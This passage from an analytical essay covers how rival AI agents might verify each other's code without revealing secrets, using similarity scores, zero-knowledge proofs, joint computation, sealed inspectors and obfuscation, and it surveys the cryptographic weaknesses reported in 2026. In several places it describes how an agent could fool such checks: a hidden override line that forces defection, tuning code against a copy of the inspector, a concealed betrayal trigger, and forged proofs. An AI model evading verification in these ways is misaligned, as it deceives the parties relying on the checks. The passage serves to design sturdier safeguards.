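Players can also sustain cooperation when the score is noisy. Suppose each player submits a threshold, and its program cooperates if the score is at or below that threshold. The score is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate and each player gets 5. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so A defects 20% of the time and B 10%. A gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.5 from B's, so its average falls to 4.7.

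This equilibrium requires mutual cooperation to be worth at least 2, because A defects twice as often as B does in response. The shape of the noise also matters. If the noise follows a bell curve and mutual cooperation is worth exactly 2, the programs can cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

A suitable score can also rule out very unequal deals. In symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, regardless of what the other player does, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the score meets three conditions. The score must treat the players alike, be lowest for exact copies, and allow a player to look as different as possible from its opponent while playing any strategy.

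Scores suit neural networks better than full disclosure does. When two networks read each other, at least one has to take in a network as large as itself, but any network can take in one number. In the researchers' experiments, networks that started from random weights usually learned to defect. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents went on to reach partly cooperative equilibria.

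The score has to come from a source both players trust, such as a mediator or evidence that the programs share a code base. It also has to cover whatever decides the action, because similarity in other respects is weak evidence of how a program will act. In the example with thresholds, A can't defect more often without increasing the gap. If the score instead counted how many weights two networks share, A could add one line of code that replaces the network's answer with "defect", and the score would not change.

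### Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

Arms control offers a physical example of proving one fact about an object while hiding the rest. Under a treaty to dismantle nuclear warheads, a state might hand over fakes and keep the real ones. Inspectors therefore want to check each object, but the state wants to keep the design secret. In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed comparing each object with a warhead that the inspectors already trust, such as one they chose from a deployed missile.

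1. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each spot. On their own, these counts would form an image of the design.
2. Before the test, the state secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If about 700 neutrons would get through a real warhead at one spot, it loads about 300 there, for a total of 1,000. It does the same everywhere, so a real warhead produces a blank image.
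3. The inspector chooses at random which set of loaded detectors goes behind the trusted warhead and which goes behind the object.

A fake that lets 800 neutrons through at that spot produces a total of 1,100. Counts around 1,000 typically vary by about 32, so the difference stands out. The state could hide the fake by loading 200 instead, but if the inspector puts that set behind the trusted warhead, the total there is only 900. The state has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in each test, or about one in 1,000 over ten tests.

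The state also has to draw each starting count at random from a Poisson distribution, the pattern that random counts normally follow. The total then follows the same distribution however much of it comes from the warhead. If the state always loaded exactly 300, the total would vary by only about 26, as a count of 700 does, and an inspector who repeated the test many times could work out the secret number.

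The test shows whether the object matches the trusted warhead, and leaks nothing if it does. If the state submits the wrong object or loads the detectors incorrectly, the image can reveal part of the design. The inspectors also have to be right to trust the warhead used for comparison. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tried the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and it detected differences between them.

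An AI agent can easily prove that two files match, but B usually wants to know what the code will do, and there may be no trusted peaceful agent to compare A with. The warhead test also has the advantage of passing neutrons through the object itself. A proof about a program concerns a file, so B still has to establish that A is running that file.

### Zero-knowledge proofs about programs

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. In a standard example, A wants to prove that it can colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. A shuffles the colours at random and locks each region's colour in a separate box. B picks two neighbouring regions, and A opens their boxes to show that the colours differ. They repeat this, and A reshuffles the colours before every round, so B learns nothing about the rest of the map.

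If A has no valid colouring, at least one neighbouring pair will be wrong. With 1,000 pairs, B has at least a 0.1% chance of finding it in each round, and after 10,000 rounds A escapes detection less than once in 20,000 attempts. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that a prover can turn any statement with a quickly checkable certificate into a colouring problem of this kind. Digital commitments, which are short strings that fix a value without revealing it, replace the boxes.

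Because a formal proof can be checked quickly, A can commit to its code and prove in zero knowledge that there is a proof, at most *k* characters long, that the committed program cooperates with B's. This is exactly the fact DupocBot needs. B learns that the statement is true, along with an upper limit on the code's size and whatever the statement gives away. For example, if A proves that it has a hidden weapon, B learns that the weapon exists.

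The method only hides a proof that A already has, so if nobody can prove that a large network is peaceful, nobody can prove it in zero knowledge either. For large networks, researchers have mostly proved a narrower claim, that the committed weights produce a particular output from a particular input. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) did this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Generating each proof took up to 15 minutes, compared with around a second to run the model, but the proof was under 200 kilobytes and B could check it in seconds. Newer systems are probably faster.

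Each such proof reveals to B how the network responds to one input. B could use a thousand of these reliable observations to plan an attack as well as to decide whether to trust A. B also has to trust the cryptography, its own specification, and the evidence that A runs the committed code.

### Computing a war's outcome from secret inputs

Sometimes the fact that matters, such as who would win a war, depends on both sides' secrets. In the 1980s, Andrew Yao and others developed ways for parties to compute an answer together without showing each other their inputs. Addition illustrates the basic idea. Suppose A has 30 data centres and B has 10, and they count in a system that returns to 0 after 999. A splits 30 into two random parts, 412 and 618, and gives B the second. B splits 10 into 275 and 735 and gives A the first. A adds 412 and 275 to get 687, B adds 618 and 735 to get 353, and the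 two results add up to 40.

Each part looks random on its own, so the two sides learn only the total from the protocol. But the total can reveal a secret, because A can subtract its own 30 from it and learn that B has 10.

Two rivals could use a longer calculation of this kind to simulate a war and report only how to divide the prize, rounding the answer to limit what it reveals. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10, both sides prefer peace as long as A's percentage share is less than 10 points from its percentage chance of winning. Rounding A's share to the nearest 10 moves it by at most 5 points, so both sides still prefer peace, and B learns A's chance only to within 5 points. If the war would be more destructive, the agents can round more coarsely and reveal less.

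False inputs are a bigger problem. The protocol proves that the calculation was correct, but an unarmed A can still enter "armed" and collect a larger share. To prevent this, the inputs need signatures from trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs that link them to A's committed code. Some inputs, such as the size of a hidden reserve, may have neither. The sides also have to agree on the simulation, but may disagree about how well it represents a war.

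One agent may also learn the answer before the other does and quit. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties cannot even toss a perfectly fair coin this way if one of them can stop early. The agents could reduce the problem by giving the disputed resources to representatives that act on the answer automatically.

Large simulations would also be slow. *PUMA* (2023) ran a language model with 7 billion parameters on secret inputs split among three servers, and took about five minutes to produce each token (roughly a short word). It assumed that all three servers followed the protocol and that no two of them shared what they held.

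### Sealed inspectors and mediators

The sealed box described earlier could hold A's full code and an AI inspector that reports only yes or no. The inspector could answer questions that nobody knows how to state formally, such as whether A is planning an attack.

A one-bit answer limits what B learns from each inspection, but B could still learn a 128-bit key by asking about a different bit in each of 128 inspections. A should therefore limit the number of inspections and approve the question in advance. It should also have the box report at a fixed time, so that the timing reveals nothing.

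If A knows which inspector B will use, it can practise against a copy and adjust its code until it passes, so B would do better to choose the inspector after A has committed to its code. A can accept an unfamiliar inspector if it trusts the box to release only one bit and erase the rest, because even a hostile inspector could then leak only that bit. Both sides rely on the hardware, including its resistance to the physical attacks described earlier. The inspector could also approve code that contains an undetectable backdoor.

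A mediator is a third party that both agents trust, and it may not need to read any code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can let the mediator choose its action. If both do, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects for that player. A player who stays out when the other joins gets at most 1, while each gets 5 if both join, so both do best to join. The mediator reveals nothing about either agent to the other.

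A mediator that also inspects the agents must be as honest and secure as a neutral arms inspector. The world's two most powerful agents may find no third party strong enough to resist pressure from either of them. Joint computation can replace the mediator with a protocol, but a protocol cannot take control of weapons or territory by itself.

### Code that others can run but not understand

Obfuscation scrambles a program so that others can run it without learning how it works. If A gave B a scrambled copy of itself, B could simulate A's decision, as Oesterheld's program requires, without being able to read A's methods.

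Ideally, the scrambled program would reveal nothing beyond its outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Indistinguishability obfuscation gives a weaker guarantee. If two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from. For example, one program might compute 2*x* and the other *x* + *x*. This guarantee protects a secret if some equivalent program works without containing it, but it may not protect a secret that every equivalent program must contain.

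Obfuscation leaves A's behaviour exposed. B can run the scrambled copy as often as it likes and look for a winning trick, as the attackers did with KataGo. Scrambling may also hide an instruction in A's code to betray B on a certain date. B can't tell an honest agent protecting its methods from a cheat hiding a trigger, so it should accept scrambled code only with a proof that the original had the property B cares about. The known methods are still far too slow for large programs.

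### The cryptography behind these methods

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so better software cannot repair them. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and withheld their methods. They also said the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

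The statement does not name the weak systems, but an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued three days earlier gives some clues. Valsorda (2026) notes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the NSA asks organisations to look for most elliptic curves smaller than 384 bits and for cryptography based on pairings, a special operation on elliptic curves. The NSA still allows the older RSA system as a temporary measure. Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

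Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that on 6 December the foundation behind the Ethereum blockchain urged users of Tornado Cash to withdraw their money, because today's computers could attack a cryptographic system that Tornado Cash uses. Tornado Cash lets people withdraw money by giving a zero-knowledge proof that they deposited it, and these proofs rely on pairings. If the weakness lets an attacker forge such proofs, an AI agent could use it to forge a proof that its code has a property it lacks.

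The foundation also said ordinary Ethereum wallets are safe. Those wallets use a 256-bit elliptic curve without pairings, so either the practical attack is narrower than Valsorda inferred or attacking ordinary curves still takes too many resources. Either way, pairings now look like a poor basis for a proof between rivals.

The post-quantum standards mostly rely on lattice problems, which also came under attack that autumn. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, examines a quantum algorithm for lattices with extra algebraic structure. The algorithm runs much faster than experts had thought possible as the structured parts grow, but the standards keep those parts small. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the two main standards.

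Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for them. CIRG also mentions attacks on structured lattices that run slightly faster than exponential time on ordinary computers. These use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. CIRG expects the quantum attack to improve and recommends combining systems based on different mathematics.

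| Method | What it relies on | After autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron comparison of warheads | Physics and random choices | Unaffected |
| Very short zero-knowledge proofs | Usually pairings | Doubtful |
| Longer zero-knowledge proofs | Hash functions | No reported weakness |
| Joint computation between two agents | Public-key cryptography | Possible with lattices |
| Joint computation with enough honest parties | Private channels, no hard problems | Unaffected if the channels are secure |
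| Signed statements from hardware | Digital signatures | Some need replacing |
| Obfuscation | Usually pairings and newer assumptions | Doubtful |

The 15-minute proofs for language models used a pairing-friendly curve, and a safer replacement may not be as fast. Intel's hardware signs its statements with P-256, one of the curves Valsorda considers weak. If he is right, a rival might eventually be able to forge those statements without physical access to a chip.

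Very capable agents also face the difficulty that no digital commitment can protect both sides against unlimited computing power. If the string A publishes matches only one program, a powerful enough B can find that program by trying every possibility. If it matches several, a powerful enough A can later reveal any of them as the one it committed to. So one side has to assume that the other can't solve some mathematical problem, and nobody has proved that hard enough problems exist.

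A would prefer a commitment that can never reveal its secrets, since B can store the commitment and attack it years later. B could accept this kind because the proof only needs to be sound when B checks it. But B would then be relying on A not having secretly found a way to forge proofs. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries to the US government, but an agent preparing for a war would have strong reason to keep such a discovery secret. B can ask A to prove the same statement in two ways that rely on unrelated mathematics, so that A would need two secret breakthroughs to deceive it.
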